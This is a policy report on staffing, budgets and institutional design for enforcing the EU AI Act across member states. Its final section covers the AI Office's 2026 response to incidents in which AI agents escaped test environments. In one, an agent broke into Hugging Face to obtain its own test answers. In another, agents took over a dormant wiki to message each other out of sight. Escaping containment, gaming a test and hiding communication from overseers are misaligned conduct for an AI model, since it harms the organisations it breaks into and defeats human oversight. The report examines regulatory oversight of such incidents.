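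Sources conflict on whether Denmark has appointed its national authorities. The Future of Life Institute lists an August 2025 law appointing the Danish Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. But a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. Both could be right if the 2025 law covers only the parts of the AI Act that already applied then.

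These delays have probably not yet caused any authority to miss a compulsory incident report. In the hypothetical case of the biased hiring software, however, neither Portugal nor Slovakia was ready in June 2026. Portugal had announced that its telecoms regulator would take on the role, and Slovakia had a draft law. If that did not change, the Austrian company would not know for certain where to send its two reports.

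Late appointments also leave less time for hiring, because an authority cannot easily recruit engineers before it has legal powers and a budget. If a national authority appointed in early 2027 hired as slowly as the AI Office, it could still have empty posts when the first reports arrived.

A missing contact point can already cause problems, because national authorities must go through it when they ask the AI Office to act on a suspected breach, and the Office replies through it too. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the German contact point as the link between Germany's authorities, the AI Office and regulators abroad.

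### One lead authority or many sector regulators

Cyprus chose the simplest design, making its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. Finland divided the work among existing regulators, including those for energy, medicines, and transport and communications. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named 15 market surveillance authorities and announced in September 2025 that it was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. A Dutch bill of April 2026 would divide the work among ten authorities.

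The AI Act favours the second design. By default, the regulator that already checks a product, such as a lift or a toy, also supervises the AI in it, and financial supervisors oversee the AI that banks use. Viola asked governments to justify any departure from these defaults. So even countries with a strong lead authority tend to keep sector regulators involved, as Italy does with its central bank.

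*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classes two-thirds of 30 European countries (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as dispersed and 27% as centralised. The boundary between the groups is blurred, since the Netherlands is classed as centralised despite the bill that would involve ten regulators. Austria and Belgium are also classed as centralised, although neither had formally appointed anyone by June, so the percentages are a better guide to what governments intend than to how many authorities are working.

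A lead authority can put its AI specialists in one team, where they see enough cases to learn from them. It can also hire people with different skills for that team. But it is weaker on sector knowledge. For example, a communications regulator that receives a report about credit-scoring software may understand the model but not know which applicants a careful bank would refuse.

Sector regulators, by contrast, know their industries but need people who understand machine learning. A medicines agency, for example, knows how hospitals work, has inspectors and already deals with the manufacturers. Each regulator has to find machine learning specialists in the same small labour market that has slowed hiring at the AI Office. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities hired two, the country would need 30, compared with 38 staff in the AI Office's whole safety unit. Many of the 30 would probably see an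 AI incident only rarely and might spend most of their time on other work.

Sharing specialists would solve much of this. Article 70 refers to authorities in the plural, so a country could argue that its regulators only need to have the listed skills collectively. A small central team could then examine the software while the sector regulator judged the harm and wrote the order. Ireland planned to set up a national AI office by August 2026 to coordinate its 15 authorities, and such an office could house the team.

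Supervision seems to take more staff when it is spread across national authorities. The Commission estimated that these authorities would need 117 full-time equivalents in total for the supervision that the Omnibus moved to the AI Office, according to a Council of the European Union document. It thought the Office could do its new work with 53. The Commission was arguing for its own plan, so the true saving in staff may be smaller.

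Governments also disagree about whether to appoint data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, advised countries in 2024 to make them market surveillance authorities, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). They have experience with fundamental rights and with working independently of government, both of which matter for reports about discrimination. Some countries nonetheless left them out. Hungary instead made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, which is hard to reconcile with Article 70's requirement that authorities act independently.

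### Where the figure of 2,000 authorities comes from

The law firm CMS gives a far higher number than any of these counts. Its *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that all member states met their duty to notify the Commission and that the resulting list has around 2,000 names, which would average 74 per country.

The figure appears to count bodies that already check ordinary products. CMS refers to the Commission's lists of regulators for 38 categories of goods, and gives the Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira as examples. The categories include medical devices, lifts, tobacco, crystal glass and textile labels. Annex I does not list the laws on the last three, so inspecting those goods would not make a body an AI authority. Some bodies may also appear more than once, since one regulator often covers several kinds of goods.

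As CMS notes, many product inspectors will become AI authorities without any special appointment. When the rules for AI in products start to apply in August 2028, the office that inspects lifts will normally receive the report if a lift's AI safety component fails. But being on an old list of lift inspectors does not show that the office employs anyone who could examine the software. The figure also does not show that every country met the August 2025 deadline, because most had not yet appointed the authorities that Article 70 requires.

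Cabas Arráiz gives a much smaller figure of 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries. That is probably too low as a forecast, since Ireland alone has 15, the Netherlands plans ten, and a Latvian government report proposed 12 to 14. The number of bodies that might receive an incident report will probably end up in the hundreds, depending on how many product inspectorates each country has.

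Another 208 bodies protect fundamental rights, by CMS's count. They learn of incidents from market surveillance authorities, not from companies. All 27 countries have named these bodies, which was easier because the Act mostly gives extra powers to existing organisations. Hungary and Latvia each named one, and Spain named 20.

### Who supervises the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises AI systems used by EU institutions and agencies. It is both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority for them (Pliauškaitė, *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*), and it can fine an institution that breaks the rules.

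The Omnibus left this arrangement in place when it expanded the AI Office's powers. If the Commission used a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model, the EDPS would supervise that use, even though the AI Office supervises such systems elsewhere. The Office therefore does not have to investigate the Commission, of which it is a part.

If software for the EU's recruitment office wrongly rejected disabled candidates, its maker would presumably have to report to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), although Article 73 mentions only the authorities of member states. The EDPS would then need the same mix of skills as a national authority. Article 70 requires member states to give their national authorities adequate staff and to report on that staffing every two years, but on a literal reading it does not require anyone to report on whether the EDPS has enough staff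 for this work.

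## Budgets, staff and AI skills in six member states

Of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Italy and Lithuania, only Germany and Spain appear to have published how many people they plan to employ on AI supervision, and none appears to have published how many it has hired. The German government planned 43 posts for its lead authority, and Spain planned 41 for its AI agency. These figures understate the difference between the two countries, because Germany also expects other bodies to do work equal to more than 280 posts.

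### Germany's lead authority

The German government's bill of March 2026, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), estimates that the Federal Network Agency would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts in areas such as personnel management and IT. The total cost would be €13.5 million a year from 2026 to 2028. Pay for the specialist posts accounts for €3.7 million of that, or about €111,000 per post. The largest item is €6.3 million in running costs, mainly for IT, a regulatory sandbox and a link to the EU's database of AI systems.

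About 30 of the 43 posts are in the top tier of the German civil service, which normally requires a master's degree. Ten are in the tier below and three in the one below that. The tiers indicate seniority but not professional field, so the 30 could be mostly lawyers or mostly engineers.

The government also estimated how much working time each task would take. It assumed 1,600 hours a year for each post, which divides the 43 posts among the tasks as follows.

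| Task of the Federal Network Agency | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
| Complaints | 5.8 |
| Testing of high-risk systems | 5.8 |
| Coordination and competence centre | 4.0 |
| Regulatory sandbox | 3.3 |
| Support for innovation | 1.9 |
| Single point of contact | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Approving certification bodies | 1.0 |

Incident reports have no separate staffing line. They would presumably go to the about 18 people working in market surveillance, which in Germany also includes checks with customs officers and anonymous test purchases. This group is about half the size of the AI Office's safety unit, though the Agency can ask other federal bodies for technical help.

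The government had earlier considered a much larger team. BVDW's *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), a position paper from an association of German digital businesses, cited a plan for 129 posts at the Agency by 2027 and called it hard to achieve because skilled staff were scarce. The bill of March 2026 provided for 43, a third as many. The digital ministry's draft of September 2025 (BMDS, 2025) had left the budget figures blank pending agreement between ministries, so the finance ministry may have negotiated the number down.

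Part of the cut may also come from a change in what the government counted. The bill's time estimates mainly cover the work that German law adds and leave out much of the work that follows directly from the AI Act, including many tasks connected with high-risk systems. If that explains part of the cut, 43 is too low a forecast of what the Agency will need once incident reports arrive.

The estimate doesn't guarantee the posts either. The government expected the ministries to find the posts and money within their own budgets, and left the details to each year's budget negotiations. It also planned to revise the numbers after a review.

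### The rest of the German system

Several other German bodies would share the work. The government gave staffing figures in posts for most of them, but only in working time for the financial supervisor, the anti-discrimination agency and the 16 federal states (Länder). The table converts that time to posts at 1,600 hours each.

| Body | Posts | Top tier | Main work under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
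| Federal Network Agency | 43 | 30 | Lead authority |
| BaFin, the financial supervisor | About 20 | Nearly all | AI in banking and insurance |
| BSI, the cybersecurity agency | 13 | 11 | Technical opinions and cybersecurity |
| ZITiS, which develops IT for security agencies | 8 | 5 | Advice on AI in policing and security |
| BAuA, the workplace safety institute | 5 | 1 | Passing notifications to Brussels and other countries |
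| Data protection commissioner | 4.6 | 4.6 | Guidance and complex cases involving personal data |
| Anti-discrimination agency | About 2.5 | 2 | Sharing observations with the authorities |
| Länder authorities | About 231 | About 35 | AI in products and in the Länder's own administrations |

About 70% of the planned work would therefore fall to the Länder, whose inspectors already check most products. Only about 15% of their posts would be in the top tier, compared with 69% at the Federal Network Agency. If the 231 posts were spread evenly, each of the 16 Länder would get about 14 to cover everything from toys to medical equipment, and the office that inspects lifts might get a fraction of one post.

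The Länder figure is also the least certain. The government questioned Länder that carry out 76.5% of all Länder market surveillance and scaled up their answers. The estimate predates the Digital Omnibus, which moved machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary regime, so the need may now be smaller.

### Spain's AI agency

Spain founded AESIA, its agency for supervising AI, in 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA's initial action plan provided for 23 posts in 2023 and 41 in 2024, with staff costs of about €2.5 million in the second year.

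Only 15 of the 41 posts were in the two technical departments, which deal with testing infrastructure, certification, trends in AI and training, and two of those 15 were secretaries. Most of the other 26 posts were in legal affairs, finance, personnel and the director's office. The director would also have five outside advisers, some of whom might be technical experts. A new agency needs its own accountants and personnel managers, whereas the Federal Network Agency already had finance and personnel departments and only had to enlarge them.

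The plan budgeted €65,000 to €70,000 a year for a senior technical specialist, excluding the employer's social contributions. A head of section would cost €33,000, and a technician on an ordinary employment contract would get basic pay of about €21,400. The AI Office pays entry-level staff with a university degree €53,400, so AESIA can compete with the AI Office for a few senior people but hardly at all for junior ones. The lower cost of living in A Coruña, where AESIA is based, makes up some of the difference.

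AESIA's employees worked from home until February 2025, when they moved into a temporary office, according to the trade publication ESMARTCITY (2025). Hiring has been slow. The agency opened a competition for permanent contract staff on 25 March 2025, and on 24 October it announced who had passed the exam (AESIA, *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo*, 2026). Candidates then had to submit proof of their qualifications, and AESIA extended the deadline by ten working days. It called candidates to interviews at the end of May 2026 (AESIA, 2026) and announced the result on 1 July, 15 months after the competition opened (AESIA, *Resolución de la Dirección*, 2026).

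Six weeks later, the agency advertised again. BOE's *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026* (2026), a notice in Spain's official gazette, invited civil servants to apply for several posts that AESIA fills by choosing a candidate directly, without an exam. This route is usually faster, but only people who already work for the state can apply.

AESIA also lacked a budget approved by law in July 2025, when a transitional rule still charged its spending to its ministry (BOE, 2025). In August 2026 the Spanish cabinet let the agency commit more money for later years. The finance ministry's press release, *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026), lists the sums.

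| Purpose | Total for 2026 to 2028 |
|---|---|
| Help with administrative work | €2,250,000 |
| University chairs in AI | €2,000,000 |
| Regulatory sandbox | €1,527,180 |
| Agreement with CiTIUS, a university research centre | €300,000 |
| Agreement on tests in real conditions | €300,000 |
| Agreement on AI safety or security | €200,000 |
| Case management software | €100,000 |
| Auxiliary services | €55,000 |

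Spain is therefore buying part of its expertise from universities. This could give AESIA access to researchers who would never take a civil service exam, but grant-funded researchers have no particular duty to examine log files within seven days. The case management software, due in 2027, would probably be more useful in the first days of an incident because it could track reports, deadlines and evidence.

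### The Netherlands, Ireland, Italy and Lithuania

The AI Office of Ireland began work at the end of July 2026 with Paul Byrne as its first chief executive, according to *AI Act Round-Up*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The office is the country's single point of contact and must give the other Irish authorities access to shared technical expertise when they need it. This could spare Ireland's 15 market surveillance authorities from each hiring their own specialists, but that depends on how many specialists the new office hires. The government does not appear to have published a number.

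The Irish government seems to have changed its view of its readiness. In September 2025 it announced that Ireland was among the few countries fully ready. Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that in February 2026 it asked the other governments to consider a German idea for a later deadline for choosing national authorities, or a pause before the Commission starts infringement proceedings. Ireland may have asked out of solidarity with countries that were further behind, or because equipping its 15 authorities had proved harder than naming them.

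Under a Dutch bill of April 2026, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) would jointly coordinate the country's ten authorities, with the RDI as the contact point, according to the Future of Life Institute. The data protection authority knows fundamental rights, while the RDI knows technical equipment. A report about biased hiring software would need both kinds of expertise, so the two bodies would have to agree quickly on who does what.

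Italy gave the main role to its National Cybersecurity Agency under a law that took effect in October 2025. The agency's staff should be good at reconstructing attacks and reading logs, but many of the reports they receive will probably concern discrimination, which cybersecurity agencies don't usually handle.

Lithuania, with 2.9 million people, chose its communications regulator as an authority under the AI Act. It has started pilot projects for a regulatory sandbox and sought advice abroad. Officials from Lithuania and Poland visited Spain's AESIA in September 2026 as part of an EU project on applying the AI Act in the three countries, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

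### How the figures compare

The table relates planned posts to population.

| Country and body | Population | Planned posts | Date of plan | Filled posts | Yearly cost | Planned posts per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Federal Network Agency | 83.6 million | 43 | March 2026 | None found | €13.5 million | 0.5 |
| Germany, all federal bodies | 83.6 million | About 96 | March 2026 | None found | €19.6 million without BaFin and the anti-discrimination agency | 1.1 |
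| Germany, federal bodies and Länder | 83.6 million | About 327 | March 2026 | None found | No comparable total | 3.9 |
| Spain, AESIA | 49.1 million | 41 | Plan for 2024 | None found | €2.5 million for staff only | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 18.0 million | None found | – | None found | None found | – |
| Ireland | 5.4 million | None found | – | None found | None found | – |
| Italy | 58.9 million | None found | – | None found | None found | – |
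| Lithuania | 2.9 million | None found | – | None found | None found | – |

On these figures, Spain planned more posts per resident at its lead authority than Germany did. But the Spanish figure leaves out the sector regulators that will also supervise AI, while the full German total includes them. The Spanish plan is also at least two years older, so AESIA may since have received approval for more posts. The German cost figure for the Federal Network Agency includes IT and a sandbox, which the Spanish one does not. Staff costs per post also differ, at an average of €61,000 in the Spanish plan and €111,000 for a specialist at the German agency, though the two governments may treat pensions differently.

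Posts per million people is also a poor measure of whether an authority can cope. Larger countries probably have more incidents, but their staff do not need to understand more subjects. At AESIA's ratio, Lithuania would have two or three posts and Ireland four or five. It is hard to find three people who cover all the fields that Article 70 lists. At the ratio for Germany as a whole, Lithuania would have about 11 posts and Ireland about 21, enough for one or two people in each field. A small country therefore needs more staff per inhabitant than a large one to handle the same report equally well.

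### What is known about AI skills

Nobody appears to have published a survey or audit of AI skills at the EU's market surveillance authorities. Cabas Arráiz compiled a database of 72 bodies in 30 countries and found laws, decrees or other primary sources for 60 of them. The database covers each body's legal powers but not its staff.

The German government's survey of the Länder is the nearest substitute, but it covered working time and costs rather than skills. In the bill, the government wrote that staff at the federal authorities often have broad knowledge but lack specialist knowledge of particular fields of AI, so the new coordination and competence centre would need outside experts. It expected that need to shrink as staff gained experience. It also reported that the authorities had found it hard to estimate their future workload because they had never done anything comparable.

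Germany's admission about the limits of its existing staff is more believable because the ministries were cutting the plan at the time, whereas a government that wants money for new staff has a reason to stress such limits. Few smaller countries are likely to be better placed.

BaFin is a partial exception. In a written statement to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) pointed out that the financial supervisor already has experience in checking AI components in banks' credit risk models, though it would have to adapt this practice to the AI Act. Financial supervisors in other countries may have a similar advantage, since they have long examined the models banks use. The person best able to understand a report about credit-scoring software may therefore work for a financial supervisor rather than the lead AI authority.

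### The same failure in three places

Suppose one company's hiring software rejects nearly all applicants over 55. The fault is discovered at a private retailer in Berlin, in the city administration of Hamburg and at a retailer in Vilnius.

The Berlin case goes to the Federal Network Agency. An official there can ask the BSI for a technical opinion, consult the anti-discrimination agency and hand the legal questions to a colleague. Under the March 2026 bill, the Hamburg case goes to an authority chosen under Hamburg's own law, because the Länder supervise AI used by their public bodies. Kilian warned that this rule would fragment supervision. In its comments on an earlier draft, Hamburg's government wanted the Agency's coordination centre to help the Länder with this work too. With four posts, the centre could advise the 16 Länder on difficult points but could not investigate for them.

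The Vilnius case goes to the communications regulator. If the regulator has only one official for AI, that person has to do everything from securing the logs to informing the equality body in the same week, and no one handles the report while they are on holiday.

The official in Vilnius is much more likely than the one in Berlin to accept the company's explanation, because the Vilnius office lacks the skills and time to check it. If the company told both authorities that the retailers had chosen the wrong settings, the Berlin office could test that claim with paired CVs, while the Vilnius office might record it as the cause. The Commission would then receive two contradictory accounts of the same fault and find it harder to spot the pattern that incident reports are supposed to reveal.

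EU data protection law concentrates this kind of work in fewer authorities than the AI Act does. When a company operates in several countries, the data protection authority where it has its main establishment normally takes the lead, so a few authorities handle many of the largest cases. That overloads some of them, but it also lets them build experience. The AI Act appoints no lead authority, which spreads the work across countries but means each one needs staff who can handle a report.

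Large countries can have weak points too. If a German tax authority broke the AI Act, the Federal Network Agency could act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the Agency set a deadline and the ministry did not agree by then, the ministry would take over the case. The Agency's specialists might then never finish their investigation, however good they were. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, asked the government to consider having one authority supervise all the AI practices that the Act bans, according to comments published by the Bundestag.

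### Joint investigations and mutual assistance

The law gives weaker authorities several ways to benefit from stronger ones. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. In a joint investigation of the hiring case, Berlin's specialists could test the software once for all the countries involved, while the Lithuanian official established how the retailer in Vilnius had used it.

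But someone first has to establish that the risk is serious and exists in more than one country, and a small authority struggles to do that analysis. The larger authority is also not obliged to take part. The time estimates for the Federal Network Agency don't cover investigations on behalf of other countries, so its staff would have to take time from their own cases.

Mutual assistance is more formal. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, if an authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information it needs and still cannot, it can ask its counterpart in another country. The counterpart must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This would help the Lithuanian official if the company's offices and documents were in Germany. But the reply would come too late for the first measure, and the official would still have to know which documents to request.

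The most useful rule for a small authority may be one in the same regulation that applies without a request: if one country's authority decides that a product breaks the rules, authorities elsewhere must presume that it does unless their own investigation shows otherwise. If Germany made a well-founded decision against the hiring software, the official in Vilnius would mainly have to check that the retailer used the same version.

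These tools work well if at least one of the countries where an incident happens has a strong authority, and much less well otherwise. If a Lithuanian company sold its software only in the Baltic states, a specialist team in Berlin would have no reason to look at it. Such cases may be fairly common, because small markets attract local products.

Training spreads skills more slowly but reaches those cases too. One example is the Polish and Lithuanian visit to AESIA, although AESIA was still filling posts. AESIA has had longer than most authorities to write procedures and guidance, which visitors can copy without first hiring anybody. It has no experience yet with compulsory incident reports to pass on.

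### Whether the delay leaves enough time to hire

Governments can reply that these authorities do not yet need to be ready, since almost no compulsory incident reports will arrive before December 2027. A country that hired a full team in 2025 would have paid specialists for two years with almost no compulsory reports to handle.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because Spain's experience shows that little time is left to recruit. AESIA needed 15 months to take one group of permanent staff from announcement to selection. On the same timetable, a country would have had to open its competition by about the end of August 2026 to choose people by December 2027. If it opened one now, it would choose them in March 2028, three months after the first reports are due, and they would still have to learn the job.

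Governments can fill posts faster by transferring civil servants, borrowing engineers from another agency or offering fixed-term contracts, and a telecoms regulator may already employ people who could retrain. People found this way tend to know the administration better than they know machine learning, so they can sort reports sooner than they can investigate them.

Money could be the tighter limit. Most governments set each year's budget the autumn before, so the 2027 budgets are the last that can pay for staff well before the reports begin. A finance minister may prefer to wait for the 2028 budget if an authority has no incident reports yet. The German government planned its spending from 2026, so it would avoid this problem if the posts were created. But it made those plans before the postponement, so the ministries could argue for filling the posts later.

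New staff would have work to do in the meantime. McCann FitzGerald notes that national authorities have been able to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and most transparency rules since 2 August 2026. Two more duties took effect on 2 December: a ban on AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and a requirement for providers to mark AI-generated content. Handling complaints about these matters would teach a new team how to question a company and secure evidence. It will also take up the time of teams that are already too small, and an authority that spends 2027 answering complaints about deepfakes may reach December without having tested any hiring or credit systems.

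Authorities may not be able to make full use of the extra time if guidance comes late. In early 2026, Denmark asked for the guidance on high-risk rules to come out at least six months before the rules apply, mainly so that companies could prepare. Authorities also need time to prepare, and they cannot train staff to judge whether an incident is reportable while the Commission's definition is still a draft. Six months' notice would mean final guidance by the beginning of June 2027.

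## How the AI Office handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, but had not opened a formal investigation into either company. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each step. The companies disclosed the break-ins in late July, days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, so the incidents were the first real test of how its staff would use those powers.

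### What happened

OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had left its test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agent was trying to get the answers to its own test, as Küsters explains in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

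Two more OpenAI cases came to light later. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on a security incident named after RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

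All four cases involved general-purpose models, so they were mainly the AI Office's responsibility. National authorities have not yet faced a comparable test.

### The official response from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic each inform the Commission before going public |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that they are in talks with both companies |
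| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over models take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| 25 November | The Commission publishes an outline of its questions to both companies |
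| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had promised more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", Foo reported. The Commission could not yet compel either company to answer.

The formal requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including these two, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, found the Office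 "very cooperative" before August.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the August requests covered three topics: external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests were therefore an industry survey that touched on the break-ins, rather than an inquiry into them.

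The European Commission noted that, at the same meeting, the panel discussed two technical issues that could make future incidents harder to investigate. One is whether people can still follow what newer models are doing and why. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

It is less clear when the Office began asking specifically about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the Office sent its requests after judging the documents the companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. But in a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen listed the same three topics as the August survey and named neither company.

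The European Commission later confirmed that panel members had contributed questions about the incidents since 9 October, so the Office must have sent at least some of them after that date. In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information, including about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk. This may have been a further round of questions or a second report of the same round.

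Some October headlines said the EU was already investigating, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was expected to open them (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that this could happen in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent information requests and was assessing the replies. This was still the case on 6 December.

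Two or three months between questions and formal proceedings would be normal for the Commission. In its first case under the Digital Services Act, it requested information from the platform X in October 2023 and opened proceedings that December. The AI Office was slower at the earlier stage, between the disclosures in July and the specific questions in October.

### Which incidents the companies formally reported

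OpenAI has filed at least one formal incident report, about the German wiki. The Next Web reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing but would not say when the company had sent it. He added that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. He may have meant that OpenAI's report was too vague, or he may have been giving general advice.

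Without the incident report's date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether it was late. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident, according to Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

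OpenAI argued that neither it nor the AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The Next Web replied that the Code, which OpenAI signed, is such a standard. Both have a point, because the Code sets clear deadlines but bases them on how much harm an incident causes. Agents that take over an abandoned website may alarm researchers without seriously harming anyone.

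A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report about the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The Commission does not appear to have confirmed receiving a formal report from OpenAI or Anthropic about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other companies. The two developers may have filed reports that remain confidential. But the Office later had to ask whether the incidents affected the EU and what they had changed in response. A full report under the Code would have covered the victims and the developer's response, so the Office had either no reports or incomplete ones.

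Informal briefings create more work for a small office than formal reports do. With a formal report, the Code's template and regular updates make the company responsible for providing complete information. After a briefing, the Office's staff must work out what is missing and ask for it. They evidently did so in this case, since they found the companies' documents insufficient. This is modest evidence that the Office has people who can read a technical account critically.

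The Hugging Face case was also unusually easy to follow. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees spent 40 minutes reconstructing it at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Küsters found that their account changed how the incident should be classified. If only the company had noticed an incident, the Office would have no public reconstruction to compare with the company's confidential report.

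The Office also didn't have to discover the break-ins, because the companies told it about them. The wiki takeover is more worrying because it happened in the spring, when OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents, and there is no public evidence that the Office knew about it before OpenAI told it.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report the break-ins. Both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. Küsters adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 relates to market access, which suggests that an unreleased model would not trigger it. If that is right, neither company broke the Act by failing to report.

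People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg the opposite view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reported. Their reasoning is presumably that a company with powerful models on the EU market must assess and reduce their risks, and that poor containment during tests shows it has not done so properly.

Herbosch, who also sits on the Scientific Panel, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but doubts that future incidents will be. The difference may depend on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, while Küsters describes the model that escaped as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exemption would be much harder to apply to the part Sol played. The Commission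 could not make that argument about an incident that involved only unreleased models.

The Office's lawyers could not resolve the legal dispute by themselves, because it would take technical work to establish from OpenAI's logs which model did what.

Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An agent's accidental escape into another company's live systems happens in real-world conditions, but it does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as something a provider does deliberately to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory.

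The Code of Practice gives the Commission some more leverage. Soares reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, so they have promised to report incidents that happen before release too. But the Code is voluntary, and if the Act does not apply to a test, the Commission would struggle to fine a company just for breaking its promise. It could still refuse to accept the signature as evidence that the company manages risk well.

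### Why the response took months

The late start of the Office's powers best explains how it handled the first weeks. Before 2 August, companies could refuse to answer its questions or to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission was negotiating access with OpenAI, was finding Anthropic harder to deal with, and had not decided which EU body would use any access it got. But the late start cannot explain why the Office took until October to send specific questions.

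The Commission has been cautious since then, probably in part because it doubts its legal position. If it opened an investigation and lost in court over Article 2(8), other companies could cite the judgment whenever something went wrong in a test. Asking questions first carries less risk, and the answers might show whether any released model was involved. But the Commission may have had no such doubts and only wanted more facts.

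The evidence on the Office's technical skill is mixed. Its staff found gaps in what the companies had given them and knew enough to ask whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor. They could also call on specialists. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired several outside organisations to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. One is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own.

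On the other hand, the Office convened the Scientific Panel only ten weeks after the disclosures and then used questions written by the Panel's members. It may have lacked the expertise to write them itself, or it may have sensibly used experts it already had. Checking the companies' replies against log files or testing the models itself would be harder technical work, and there is no public record of the Office doing either in this case.

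A shortage of staff would best explain the seven weeks between the August survey and the first report of specific questions. The safety unit had 38 people in late July, and the Office had just asked more than 30 companies for detailed answers. Chloé Touzet had advised the Office to focus on a few leading developers. By surveying the whole industry, the Office learned how each company works, but it also gave its staff many replies to read while they were dealing with the break-ins.

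That is only a plausible explanation. The Commission has not said how many people worked on the case, when the companies' answers were due or how long they were. OpenAI and Anthropic may have needed much of the seven weeks to reply. Twice as many staff could have read the documents faster, but they could not have sped up the companies' replies or settled what Article 2(8) means.

Politics may also have played a part. Both companies are American. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". No public evidence shows that this pressure delayed the AI Office, but it would give the Commission's leaders a reason to want a very strong case, which takes more staff time to prepare.

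### Criticism and the Commission's replies

The first criticism came in late July, before the Office had any enforcement powers. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". The complaint was fair about the Commission's public statements but not about its contacts with the companies, since OpenAI had informed it privately. Officials disclosed those contacts only on 31 July, a day after Soares's article appeared.

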